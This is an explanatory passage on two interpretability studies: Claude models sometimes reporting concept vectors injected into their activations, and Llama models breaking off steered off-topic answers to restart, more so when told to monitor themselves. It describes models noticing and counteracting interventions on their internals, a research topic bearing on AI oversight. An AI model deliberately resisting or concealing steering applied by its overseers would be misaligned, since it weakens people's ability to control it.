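A steered model sometimes reports that something has been added to its activations. The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by adding vectors for specific concepts to several Claude models and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. Lindsey counted a report only if it came before the model had written anything about the concept, since otherwise the model could have inferred the steering from its own text.

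At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It made no such report in 100 trials without a vector. To check whether steering simply made the model more inclined to answer yes, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The vectors didn't push those answers towards yes. The model usually didn't report weak vectors, and very strong ones made its answers confused. Because it missed most injections even at the best layer and strength, its reports can't replace checking the activations.

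A model can also recover from steering without being asked about it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* used sparse-autoencoder directions to push models off topic while they answered questions. A model occasionally began an irrelevant answer, broke off, and started again with a better one, even though the vector was still active. This happened more often in Llama 3.3 70B than in smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

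The researchers identified 26 features in Llama 3.3 70B that responded to off-topic text. Switching these features off cut the rate of fresh attempts by about a quarter, so they can be only part of the mechanism behind the recoveries. Telling the model to monitor its own answers raised the rate about fourfold. The surrounding prompt can therefore change how well a steering vector works, and an engineer who tests a vector without the product's system prompt may overestimate its effect.
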